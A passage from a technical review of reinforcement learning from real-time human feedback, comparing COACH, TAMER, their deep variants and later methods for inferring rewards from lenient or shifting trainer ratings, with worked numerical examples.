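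*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH algorithm to tasks in Minecraft, provides some indirect evidence. It reports that feedback gradually decreased as the agent learned. A moving standard would explain the decrease, but so could fatigue. The paper proposes a thorough study with non-expert trainers as future work.

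In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated simulated robots. They often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned similar total rewards under the task's scoring rule, whereas a simulated teacher would have rated such attempts alike. A moving reference point could produce this pattern, but so could careless ratings or opinions about qualities the scoring rule doesn't measure, such as how smoothly a robot moves.

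### Can trainers tell how the agent behaves now?

A trainer whose feedback depends on an agent's policy has to know roughly what that policy is. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that trainers would have to "peer inside" the learner to see its policy, and that in practice they estimate it from the agent's actions. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from feedback than to whether users can tell if their feedback has improved a policy.

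In *Can You See How I Learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Hou and colleagues tested what people infer from watching a robot learn. Thirty-four people watched clips of a simulated cleaning robot finding its way around a room and a robot arm pushing a box of medicine across a table. The clips came from the early, middle and late stages of each robot's training, and after each one the participants estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned. They could only watch, so their feedback couldn't change the behaviour they were judging.

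The average estimates rose over time for both robots. People also judged that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and that the arm learned faster later, which matched the robots' actual learning curves. Expecting a robot in training to improve could explain why people gave later clips higher estimates, but it wouldn't produce that difference between the robots.

This is fairly good evidence that people as a group can follow an agent's overall progress. It agrees with Ho and colleagues' eight-day experiment, where ratings of the dog's ability closely tracked its scripted improvement. But an individual trainer may be less accurate than the average. Participants also had help that a trainer may lack, because the researchers had explained each robot's objectives and rewards, and the clips condensed long training runs into a few minutes (94 seconds for the cleaning robot's 10,000 attempts).

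To estimate an advantage, the trainer also needs to know how often the agent takes each action in a particular state and what usually follows, not just how much the agent has learned overall. A cleaning robot that has learned 60% of its task might behave perfectly in one corner of the room and at random in another. A trainer who judges every action against the robot's general level will be too generous in the first corner and too strict in the second.

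People can also mistake random behaviour for a plan. When Hilpert and colleagues interviewed nine other people, observers readily attributed goals and strategies to a simple learning program on a grid. One thought it was systematically moving down one square, then two, then three. Others believed it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although it was not rewarded for safety. The researchers warn that observers may see too much deliberate strategy in such programs.

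Random behaviour makes the agent's policy hard to judge, even for a trainer who doesn't read plans into it. Suppose a learning dog steps left from the starting square half the time. There is a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that it does something else on both of its first two trips. If it then steps left on the third, a trainer who has watched only those trips may praise the step as a new achievement, even though the dog was already as likely to step left on the first two.

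## 2017 to 2021: algorithms that treat feedback as improvement over current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues turned the idea that ratings track improvement into an algorithm. Their COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, uses each rating to adjust the agent's policy directly, whereas TAMER first builds a model that predicts ratings. (Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar gave the same acronym to a different method in 2015. In their COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans, which *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) extends, the trainer advises the agent how to change its action instead of judging it.)

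### Putting the trainer where the critic was

COACH is a *policy gradient* method. The policy has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and the algorithm repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that raises the agent's expected total reward. Averaged over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes, that direction is

Q(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s)

The second factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make action a more likely in state s. The logarithm keeps the algorithm from strengthening an action simply because the agent tries it more often.

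Subtracting a number from Q doesn't change the average direction, as long as the number depends only on the state. If the algorithm subtracts V(s), what remains is the advantage. Many programs estimate the advantage with an *actor-critic* design. The actor is the policy. The critic learns an estimate of V from the rewards and uses it to judge each step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

COACH has no critic. It puts the trainer's rating f where the advantage would stand:

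θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s)

Here α is the step size. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence counts as 0, so it changes nothing. This treatment of silence would have suited Cobot, the chat-room program whose contented users stopped responding. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest trying COACH in that setting.

The algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the rating equals Q(s,a) − v(s) on average. Here v(s) can be any number that doesn't depend on the action. If v is the state value V, the rating is an advantage, and if v is 0, the rating is the action value Q.

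COACH can therefore tolerate some ratings that aren't advantages. In the dog experiment, people tended to criticise a familiar step that would be rated 0 if ratings were advantages. If they would have been equally strict about every other step from that square, their strictness would be part of v(s) and would make no difference on average. The comparison covered only one step, so it can't show whether they would have been as strict about the others.

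### What a trainer who reports advantages would do

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that advantage feedback reproduces three techniques used by professional animal trainers. The example below shows how the advantages of three actions, with fixed values of 2 (bad), 6 (alright) and 10 (good), change with the agent's habits.

| How often the agent takes the bad / alright / good action | Average value | Rating for bad | Rating for alright | Rating for good |
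|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 3.2 | −1.2 | +2.8 | +6.8 |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 6.0 | −4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 8.8 | −6.8 | −2.8 | +1.2 |

Praise for the good action fades from +6.8 to +1.2 as the agent adopts it, and would reach 0 if the agent always took it. This saves the trainer effort. The trainer also doesn't need to announce when training is over, because there is less and less to respond to.

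Bigger improvements receive higher ratings. For the agent with mostly bad habits, the good action receives +6.8 and the alright one +2.8, which directs the learner toward the behaviour that matters most.

The alright action earns praise at first and criticism later. A trainer who praised only perfect behaviour might wait a long time to see any, especially if the agent has many possible behaviours to search through. Praising each improvement gives the agent a direction to follow from the start.

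### Why leniency cancels on average

A lenient trainer who adds the same amount to every rating changes only v(s). The simplest case has two actions and a *softmax* policy, in which each action has a numerical preference and its probability is

π(a) = e^preference(a) / (sum of e^preference over all actions)

If the agent takes the first action and receives a rating f, the first action's preference changes by f × (1 − π₁), before multiplying by the learning rate, where π₁ is the probability of taking the first action. If it takes the second action and receives the same rating, the first action's preference changes by −f × π₁. When the two actions are equally likely, these changes are f/2 and −f/2.

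| Trainer | Ratings of the two actions | Change if the agent takes the first | Change if it takes the second | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports advantages | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Adds 1.5 to both | +2, +1 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| No longer praises the first | 0, +1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The lenient trainer praises both actions, yet the expected change is the same as with the trainer who reports advantages. The same holds for any number of actions. If the trainer adds c to every rating, the extra expected change is

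Σ π(a|s) c ∇ log π(a|s) = c ∇ Σ π(a|s) = c ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change in the parameters can raise all of them at once.

But the extra praise cancels out only on average, which doesn't help much if the agent has to learn from a few dozen ratings. With accurate advantages, every rating in the example moves the preference by +0.25, whereas with the lenient trainer it moves up by 1 or down by 0.5, depending on which action the agent took. If the steps are small enough that the policy hardly changes, it takes about nine ratings for the expected progress to match the typical random error. If the trainer added 10 to both ratings instead of 1.5, it would take about 400. In practice the policy does change, so an agent that tries the worse action first may get stuck with it.

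Leniency also has to be the same for every action in the state. In the last row of the table, the trainer has stopped praising the better action because the agent has learned it, but still gives +1 for an acceptable alternative. The expected change is now in the wrong direction, and would still be −0.09 if the agent already took the better action 90% of the time.

A trainer who reported advantages would avoid this by criticising the alternative once the agent knew something better. The dog experiment suggests that many people do this, since participants who had watched two good trips tended to criticise the alright step. But fading praise alone isn't enough for COACH, which also needs the trainer's standard for the other actions to rise at the same time.

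### Real-time COACH

The basic update assumes that a rating arrives immediately and refers to a single action. MacGlashan and colleagues' practical version, Real-time COACH, relaxes both assumptions. To allow for human reaction time, it applies each rating to what the agent was doing d steps earlier. It also sums presses made in quick succession, so the trainer can give stronger feedback.

To let one rating affect a whole sequence of actions, it uses an *eligibility trace*, a running record e of recent actions that fades by a factor λ at every step:

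e ← λe + ∇ log π(a|s), for the action d steps ago

θ ← θ + α f e

With λ = 0, only one action gets credit. On a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds, λ = 0.95 gives an action one second earlier about 21% of the credit, and one a minute earlier almost none. With λ = 0.9999, the action a minute earlier gets 83%. Real-time COACH keeps several traces at once, and the trainer can choose between them with different buttons.

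Long traces bring back a problem that COACH was meant to avoid. Sow and Taylor (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Variance-Reduced Policy-Dependant Human Feedback*, work out what happens if the algorithm saves up its changes until the end of an attempt. Each action then gets credit for

f₀ + λf₁ + λ²f₂ + …

where f₀ is the rating of the action itself and the rest are the ratings of later ones. This is the discounted total that an ordinary reward-maximising agent would use, with λ in place of γ. Bahrpeyma classes COACH as guidance that acts on the gradient rather than as a reward, but with a long trace there is little difference.

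The constant that a lenient trainer adds to each rating then no longer cancels if the task ends at the goal, because the agent collects more of it by prolonging the attempt. This can create what Knox and Stone call a positive circuit.

Sow and Taylor treat feedback as reward and put a critic back into the algorithm. The critic learns to predict the total of future ratings, and the agent learns from the difference between the outcome and that prediction. This is a standard way to reduce the random error that a constant adds. But maximising total feedback again requires a discount factor and the precautions that Knox and Stone recommended against positive circuits.

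### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on a grid of eight squares by five. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the other end of the same row. The six squares between were forbidden, so the shortest safe route took nine moves. A program supplied one of three kinds of feedback:

- Task feedback was +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden square and 0 otherwise.
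- Action feedback was the same, plus +1 whenever the agent made a move that belonged to an optimal policy.
- Improvement feedback was the exact advantage of each move, calculated from the learner's current policy and the task rewards.

The researchers ran each combination 99 times and compared the median number of steps to the goal. They cut off any attempt after 1,000 steps.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
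|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Action | Failed, because it avoided ending the attempt | Best by a small margin | Good |
| Improvement | Struggled for a long time, and 14% of runs were still failing after 100 attempts | Very poor for about ten attempts, and 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each of the three algorithms did best with the feedback that suited its design. Only COACH learned reasonably well under every type of feedback, although it needed a different λ for task feedback. A designer who doesn't know how people will rate might therefore prefer COACH.

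The experiment involved no people. A program gave the improvement feedback, which was more accurate than any person could give because the program knew the learner's exact policy and calculated the advantage without error. A human trainer has to guess the policy from a few attempts.

The 29% also says less about TAMER than it seems to. The researchers used a simplified version that added up ratings:

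prediction ← prediction + α × rating

The 2009 algorithm moves its prediction towards the latest rating instead. If the prediction for an action is 4, the step size is 0.2 and the new rating is +1, the 2009 algorithm lowers the prediction to 3.4, while the simplified version raises it to 4.2. Because the two can respond to fading praise in opposite ways, the failure rate of one does not reliably predict that of the other. The simplified version also tends to favour whichever action has been praised most often.

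### A robot that unlearned what the trainer praised

TAMER's original learning method caused a different failure when MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose whether to drive forwards or backwards, turn either way or do nothing. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 using buttons on a Nintendo Wii controller. Feedback of +1 or −1 used the short trace (λ = 0.95), and +4 used the long one (λ = 0.9999).

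The robot learned all five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked:

- In push–pull, it approached a distant pink ball and backed away from a near one.
- In hide, it backed away from a near ball and turned away from a distant one.
- In ball following, it drove to the ball.
- In alternate, it went back and forth between the ball and an orange-topped cylinder.
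- In cylinder navigation, it drove to the cylinder.

The trainer taught the last two behaviours in stages. For alternate, the robot learned to approach the ball and turn away from it, then learned the same for the cylinder. For cylinder navigation, the trainer used luring, a method from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a single +4, which strengthened everything the robot had done on the way.

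With TAMER, the robot learned the first three behaviours but not the two that required stages. It kept forgetting earlier lessons when it learned new ones. In the "alternate" behaviour, training with the cylinder damaged what it had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course. Luring failed because TAMER has no way to credit one rating to a long sequence of actions.

The researchers then set up a case that reliably made TAMER unlearn. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, which added up to a strong rating. Next they taught it to drive forward for the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded this with a single press, and the robot then drove forward.

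The grid example shows why. Suppose the robot predicts a rating of 4 for staying and 3.5 for driving forward. A single +1 for staying is below 4, so that prediction falls to 3.4 and driving forward becomes the better option. This is a serious problem when a trainer's praise naturally fades, because mild approval of a well-learned action works as criticism. With the 2009 algorithm, complete silence would have been safer because the algorithm ignores it.

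COACH avoids this failure because it compares each rating with zero, so any positive rating for staying makes staying more likely. But this also means that mild praise for a bad action makes that action more likely, at least until the agent has tried the alternatives. TAMER copes better with a trainer who is equally generous about every action, while COACH copes better with one whose praise fades, and people seem to have both habits.

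In the robot study, one of the paper's co-authors did all the training, knew how both algorithms worked, and deliberately used both fading praise and larger ratings for larger improvements, so the study can't show which habit matters more. MacGlashan and colleagues present the results as qualitative. The results show that COACH can work on a fast, noisy robot with an expert trainer.

### Deep COACH in Minecraft

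The TurtleBot relied on image features that the researchers had designed by hand for two coloured objects. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues replaced these with a neural network that learned from the pixels of the video game Minecraft. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes their algorithm, Deep COACH, which makes four main changes to COACH.

First, before human feedback began, the researchers collected 10,000 images by letting the agent act at random, and trained a network to compress each image into 100 numbers from which it could reconstruct the picture. This part then stayed fixed, and human feedback adjusted only a small network on top of it.

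Second, the agent uses each rating more than once. It stores the rating with a window of up to ten steps that led to it, and repeatedly learns from random batches of 16 windows. The policy has usually changed since those steps, so the algorithm weights each one by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it.

Third, the agent always takes the action to which its policy currently gives the highest probability, because a trainer would find random behaviour hard to interpret. Fourth, the algorithm pushes the policy towards giving all actions similar probabilities, so that a few ratings can change which action has the highest probability.

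Two of the authors trained the agent on two tasks in a Minecraft room of 10 by 10 squares. The game ran at a fifth of its normal speed to give them time to react. They compared Deep COACH with the original COACH, which applied a simpler policy to the same compressed images, and with Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER.

In the first task, the agent had to find a gold block in the middle of the room. Over five trials, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach it consistently after a few attempts, while COACH sometimes didn't reach it at all. In the second, the agent had to keep walking clockwise round the edge of the room. Over three trials, only Deep COACH produced a steady patrol. Deep TAMER's agent stopped often, sometimes turned left and right without getting anywhere, and in some trials permanently lost the behaviour it had learned. Deep COACH's agent sometimes cut across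 the room, but it nearly always recovered.

Deep COACH needed fewer than 100 ratings per task and 10 to 15 minutes of training, which is impressive for an agent learning from pixels. However, the researchers explicitly don't claim that most users would succeed.

The original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, whatever feedback it received. The researchers suspect that mapping a large image to a few actions caused this. The softmax formula suggests another possible reason. A rating of −1 lowers an action's preference by 0.5 when the action has a probability of 50%, but by only 0.01 when the probability is 99%. COACH therefore learns least from criticism of an action when the agent is almost certain to choose it, which may be when the trainer most wants to change the agent's behaviour.

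Deep COACH's design also weakens the argument that leniency cancels out. That argument requires the agent to choose actions at random according to its policy, so that it tries them all, but Deep COACH takes the most probable action. (The paper presents this as consistent with COACH, but MacGlashan and colleagues' published algorithm draws actions at random.) Suppose an agent slightly prefers the worse of two actions, and the trainer rates the better one +2 and the worse one +1. The agent takes the worse action, receives praise and keeps taking it, so it never receives the +2. If the trainer rated both actions 1.5 points lower, at +0.5 and −0.5, the agent would receive criticism and soon switch.

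The two trainers gave mostly negative feedback early in the block-finding task, which is what such an agent needs. Most trainers in the earlier studies of Tetris and Sophie's Kitchen gave more praise than punishment from early on, so the agent might learn less well from trainers like these.

Reusing old ratings creates another problem if the trainer's standard changes. A mediocre action that earned +1 as an improvement would later earn −1, but the stored window still contains the +1. The probability ratio changes the old rating's weight but not its sign. Deep COACH also limits trainers to +1 and −1, so they cannot give larger ratings for larger improvements, which was one of the three techniques that first motivated COACH.

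### What happens when trainers use other kinds of feedback?

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked whether COACH finds good policies when the trainer gives reward feedback or policy feedback instead of reporting advantages. With reward feedback, the trainer reports only the immediate reward of each step. With policy feedback, the trainer gives 1 if the action matches the target policy and 0 otherwise.

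They found that COACH can settle on a poor policy under both, because it has no discount factor and behaves as if γ were 1. In their example, the agent can go left for a reward of about 4 now and 10 on the next step, or right for about 10 now and nothing later. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5, going left is worth 9 and the agent should go right, but COACH would treat going left as worth 14 and choose it.

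It is less clear whether COACH converges with advantage feedback. The paper's abstract lists this among the cases where COACH can behave suboptimally, but a later section accepts MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that it should converge. The two claims may be compatible. Advantages already include the discounting of future rewards, but COACH, unlike the policy gradient, doesn't give less weight to states the agent reaches later. That shouldn't matter if the policy has separate parameters for every state. But if states share parameters, as in a neural network, the algorithm has to compromise between them, and the wrong weights can lead to a suboptimal policy.

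Shah and colleagues' alternative, E-COACH (episodic COACH), restores the missing weight. It multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 the tenth step after the start counts for about 35% as much as the start. The trace doesn't fade within an attempt and resets when the next one begins:

θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

E-COACH provably converges under all three kinds of feedback, assuming a consistent trainer. For reward feedback, its expected update matches that of REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient algorithm. For advantage feedback, the trace credits each action with its own advantage and all later ones. The later advantages average out to zero because an agent that follows its policy does neither better nor worse than its own average, so only the action's own advantage remains in the expected update.

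E-COACH may converge only to a local optimum or to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero even though better policies lie nearby.

The proof for policy feedback also depends on an assumption that many tasks don't meet. It treats each 1 as a reward and argues that the target policy must earn the highest total, because it receives

1 + γ + γ² + …

and any mistake would remove a term. That is true if the agent can go on earning 1 at every step. But if the task ends at the goal, the praise ends too, and a farsighted agent can earn more by stepping back and forth, like the robot in the corridor. The proof would hold if the trainer kept giving 1 to an agent that stayed at the goal.

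Shah and colleagues ran E-COACH, Q-learning and TAMER ten times each on a 10-by-10 grid with simulated feedback. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with reward feedback and had difficulty with advantage feedback. In MacGlashan and colleagues' earlier comparison, Q-learning had failed with feedback that praised correct actions. The two Q-learning results may differ because of how each experiment handled arrival at the goal, which determines whether an agent can collect more reward by moving in a loop than by reaching the goal.

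Nobody has proved that Q-learning works with advantage feedback, although it did on this grid. The agent's policy changes the ratings and the ratings change the policy, so both have to converge together. Shah and colleagues suggest that reducing the step size in the right way might achieve this. In a 2026 review, Bahrpeyma asks more broadly whether other methods become unstable because they treat signals about relative progress as rewards.

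### Tests with people who didn't design the algorithm

The main demonstrations of COACH and Deep COACH used three trainers in total, all of them authors. According to *GUIDE* (2024), studies of real-time human feedback often relied on the designers themselves, on fewer than ten people, or on a program that simulated a trainer.

*GUIDE* and *CREW* (2024) report larger, later studies, with 50 people each, but they tested algorithms other than COACH. *GUIDE* treats the trainer's continuous ratings as rewards, and *CREW* used a version of Deep TAMER. The studies show that researchers can recruit enough ordinary trainers for a proper comparison, but they don't show how COACH would perform in one.

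*Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) calls it an open question whether people prefer to give the kind of feedback TAMER assumes or the kind COACH assumes. It omits a technical comparison of the two algorithms because their different assumptions make a fair one difficult. For example, researchers can't simply record one set of ratings and give it to both. If the trainer's standard shifts with the agent's performance, ratings given to a TAMER agent reflect that agent's progress and would be wrong for a COACH agent that had learned faster or slower.

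## 2020 to 2026: recovering a reward from relative and lenient ratings

Ratings recorded with one agent could train another if an algorithm could separate what the trainer values from the standard they held at the time. COACH uses ratings only to adjust the policy, so it doesn't separate the two. Other algorithms infer a reward from the ratings, so the agent can keep learning after the trainer has left. How well this works depends on whether the algorithm assumes the right relationship between ratings and behaviour.

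### A rating with a moving standard

One simple version of that relationship is

f = q(x) − m + c + noise

Here f is the rating, q(x) is the quality of behaviour x, m is the reference point and c is the trainer's leniency. The noise covers slips and lapses of attention.

Suppose the reference point is always the quality of the previous attempt and there is no noise. Bad, alright and good behaviour again have qualities of 2, 6 and 10, and the agent's attempts are bad, bad, alright, alright, good and alright. The table starts with the second attempt because the first has no previous attempt to be compared with.

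| Attempt | Quality | Reference point | Rating if c = 0 | Rating if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2 | 2 | 0 | +4 |
| Alright | 6 | 2 | +4 | +8 |
| Alright | 6 | 6 | 0 | +4 |
| Good | 10 | 6 | +4 | +8 |
| Alright | 6 | 10 | −4 | 0 |

With c = 0, the average rating is 0 for bad behaviour, 0 for alright and +4 for good. A learner that averages the ratings for each behaviour will therefore score bad and alright the same. If the learner is given the equation, it can recover both true 4-point gaps by treating each rating as a change in quality.

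If c = 4, a learner that adds up the ratings without allowing for leniency will think the agent improves by 4 points each time it repeats itself. But the learner can work out c from these repeats, because the quality hasn't changed and so the whole rating of +4 must be leniency. It can also work out c when the agent goes from alright to good and back. The agent earned +8 for the first change and 0 for the second, and because the gain and loss in quality cancel, the average of the two ratings is c.

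An agent that only ever improves gives the learner neither kind of evidence. If its attempts go from bad to alright to good and each improvement is rated +8, the trainer could be lenient and the gaps in quality 4, or the trainer could have no leniency and the gaps could be 8.

A real trainer's standard probably moves more slowly than this. One way to represent that is to move the reference point part of the way towards each new attempt:

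m ← m + η(q − m)

With η = 1, the reference point is the previous attempt, and with η = 0 it never moves. With η = 0.5 and no leniency, an agent that switches from bad to alright and stays there earns +4, +2, +1 and so on. The learner can infer η from how quickly praise fades, unless it fades because the trainer is getting bored. A relapse into bad behaviour would help to distinguish a raised standard from boredom, because a trainer with a raised standard should criticise it strongly, while a bored one may hardly respond.

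People don't follow this equation closely. In the dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, ratings of the alright step averaged +9.8 after bad trips, −18.3 after alright ones and −10.8 after good ones. If good is as far above alright as alright is above bad, the equation predicts about −46 after good trips. Because −10.8 is higher than −18.3, a learner that used the equation would conclude that the alright step was better than the good one.

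### What the ratings leave undetermined

Even if the equation were exactly right, a learner could not recover the absolute level of quality from the ratings. If every quality were 100 points higher, the reference point would be too, and the ratings would stay the same. The absolute level doesn't affect which behaviour is best, but it can determine whether an agent that adds up reward gets trapped in a positive circuit.

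The learner also can't identify the reference point if the agent's behaviour never varies. Suppose every attempt is alright and earns +1. The trainer could have a fixed standard of 5 and no leniency, or could compare each attempt with the previous one and add 1. Both trainers would also give +5 to the agent's first good attempt. They would differ only when the agent repeated it, because the trainer with the fixed standard would give +5 again and the other would give +1.

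Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and ask which weights are still possible after a given set of feedback. Each comparison between two routes, for example, rules out the weights that would make the rejected route better. But if every route through a building crosses the same stretch of carpet, no comparison can show whether the owner minds the robot driving on carpet.

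They also found that the most informative kind of feedback depends on how much feedback there is. With only five pieces, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because each one implies that the chosen actions were better than all the alternatives, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons did. Their teaching method first selects environments that expose different parts of the reward, then chooses feedback within them. With the same amount of feedback, it led to better behaviour in new environments than choosing uniformly. This analysis assumes that the teacher's values and standards stay fixed, so a learner faces at least as much ambiguity when they drift.

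### Putting trainers on a common scale

A simple way to correct for leniency is to *normalise* each trainer's ratings by subtracting that trainer's average and, usually, dividing by the spread. In the table above, the ratings average +0.8 without leniency and +4.8 with it, and subtracting these averages makes the two columns identical. However, bad and alright behaviour still have the same average rating, because subtracting one number from every rating in a session can't correct for a standard that moved during it.

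Normalising can also remove real differences between agents. Suppose two trainers both have a fixed standard of 5. One rates an alright attempt +1 and a good one +5, while the other rates a bad attempt −3 and an alright one +1. Subtracting each trainer's average turns both pairs into −2 and +2. The alright attempt now scores −2 from one trainer and +2 from the other, although both had rated it +1.

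*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) normalises the learner's predictions instead of the trainer's ratings. People sort short clips into classes, and a model predicts the total reward R of each clip. The algorithm then puts the totals on a scale from 0 to 1:

R̃ = (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)

*Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the method then sets the boundaries between classes so that the number of clips between two boundaries matches the number the person put in that class. If a strict trainer calls two clips out of ten good and a lenient one calls six good, the algorithm gives the lenient trainer a lower boundary for "good", so both trainers can still agree on the order of the clips.

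The model assigns a clip to class i with a probability proportional to

exp(−k(R̃ − lower boundary)(R̃ − upper boundary))

The product of the two brackets is negative only when the clip lies between the boundaries, so the probability is highest there. For boundaries of 0.4 and 0.7, a clip at 0.55 gives a product of −0.0225 and one at 0.9 gives +0.1, so the first clip fits the class better. A larger k means the algorithm assumes a more confident trainer. The method can represent trainers who use the classes in different proportions, but not one trainer who calls the same clip good in the first minute and bad in the tenth.

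Dividing rewards by their average is riskier than subtracting it, particularly when the rewards come from comparisons. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a model that learns different rewards for users with different preferences. In a maze task, dividing each user's rewards by their mean gave highly biased estimates and ruined the method's performance.

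The arbitrary level of rewards learned from comparisons can explain how dividing by their mean goes wrong. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 predict the same comparisons as −1.1, −0.1 and 0.9, because the differences between scores are the same. The mean of the second set is −0.1, and dividing by it gives 11, 1 and −9, which ranks the worst option first.

Designers can also try to keep the trainer's standard from shifting. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows each new attempt beside four that the trainer has already scored. Two have a similar predicted total reward and two follow a similar path. The trainer can revise the old scores or skip an attempt that is hard to score. About 300 scores were enough to teach a simulated robot to press a button. But only a few people used the interface (the paper gives the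 number as both two and four), and the experiment compared them with a scripted teacher and the true reward, not with people who scored without examples, so it is unclear how much the examples steadied their scores.

### Asking trainers to mark progress

If people naturally report improvement, a designer can ask them to report it. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) did this with an agent in a simulated house, in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People gave the agent instructions, such as to put a roll of tissue on the bathtub. Other people later watched recordings and marked when the agent made progress or went backwards. They made about 14 marks per five-minute recording, and 5.1 million in total.

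The learner compares moments within one recording. The team had considered asking people to compare whole recordings, but these differed too much in their rooms, conversations and tasks. The learner gives each moment a *utility*, a score for how well the episode has gone so far. If a rater marked progress between two moments, the later one should have the higher utility. The learner fits the utilities with the Bradley–Terry formula and skips pairs that have both progress and regress marks between them.

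The agent's reward for each step is the change in utility:

r_t = U(t + 1) − U(t)

If a cup in the agent's hand is worth 4 points more than a cup on the floor, picking it up earns +4 and dropping it earns −4. The rewards over an episode add up to the final utility minus the initial utility, so the agent shouldn't gain anything by picking the cup up repeatedly. But the network's input at each moment is the whole episode so far, so it could still learn to give the second pick-up a higher utility than the first. This is more likely if raters mark every pick-up but ignore the drops.

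The researchers started with an agent that had learned by imitating people, then trained it further with the new reward. In live tests, the further-trained agent succeeded in 89% of interactions, significantly more than the agent trained only by imitation. This was about 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures). In an automatic test of putting one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation-only agent.

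These results show that progress marks can train a useful reward, but the baseline agent hadn't learned from the marks at all. For a preliminary comparison more relevant to how a learner should interpret the marks, the team built another model that predicted the marks themselves. At each moment it predicted progress, regress or no mark, and it gave weaker results than the utility model.

Progress marks also have limits. Every mark counts equally, so finishing the task can count for no more than picking up the right object. The team also warns that the agent may become short-sighted. If raters usually mark a certain action as a step backwards, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

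### Comparing ratings a few seconds apart

Trainers who watch an agent learn in real time may prefer to give a continuous rating. *GUIDE* describes an interface in which the trainer's mouse position sets a value between −1 and +1 at every step. The algorithm adds this value to the task's reward. Meanwhile, it trains a neural network to predict the trainer's rating from the state and action, and this network provides the ratings after the trainer leaves.

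In one task, the agent had 15 seconds to find a treasure in a maze it could only partly see, and in another it had to catch a moving opponent. With ten minutes of human feedback, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of the same learning algorithm without feedback. It also did considerably better than a version of Deep TAMER adapted for continuous actions.

The network that replaces the trainer relies on the strong assumption that the same state and action always produce the same rating, written in the paper as H(s,a) = f. But according to the same paper, people's criteria often change during training. If a trainer rates the same action in the same state +1 early on and −1 later, the best prediction under this assumption is 0, a rating the trainer never gave.

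Pref-GUIDE, by Ji and Chen, keeps GUIDE's first phase but uses the recorded ratings differently. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and compares every pair, giving 45 comparisons. The behaviour with the higher rating is preferred, but a pair counts as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the feedback range. The algorithm then fits a reward to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula.

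The equation for f shows when this should help. If two behaviours a and b receive ratings within the same window, the difference is

f(a) − f(b) = q(a) − q(b) − (m(a) − m(b)) + noise

Comparing ratings given within the same five-second window cancels out the trainer's leniency, and also the reference point if it has hardly moved in that time. For example, a trainer's standard might be 1 early in training and 7 later. In an early window, bad behaviour earns +1 and alright behaviour +5. In a late window, three alright attempts earn −1 each and a good one earns +3. Averaged over the session, alright behaviour gets +0.5, which is less than the +1 for bad behaviour. Within the windows, however, alright behaviour is rated higher than bad, and good higher than alright.

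Short windows don't help if the standard moves with every attempt. In the earlier table with c = 0, the bad attempt earned 0 and the three alright ones earned +4, 0 and −4. Comparing the bad attempt with each alright one gives one win, one tie and one loss, so the learner still can't tell bad from alright.

Short windows also limit which behaviours the algorithm can compare directly. In the example with the two standards, bad and good behaviour never appear in the same window, so only alright behaviour links them. Without such a link, the learner has to rely on its neural network to generalise correctly. The algorithm also ignores the size of a difference, so a win by four points counts the same as a win by one.

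Ji and Chen tested the method on the recordings of the 50 trainers in *GUIDE*. After five or ten minutes of feedback from the trainers, the agents continued to learn from the inferred rewards for 15 minutes in a bowling game and 50 minutes in the other two tasks. With the 15 trainers who had scored highest on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE outperformed GUIDE in all three tasks. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure task. Comparisons between noisy ratings can still be wrong, and Pref-GUIDE uses each rating in many comparisons.

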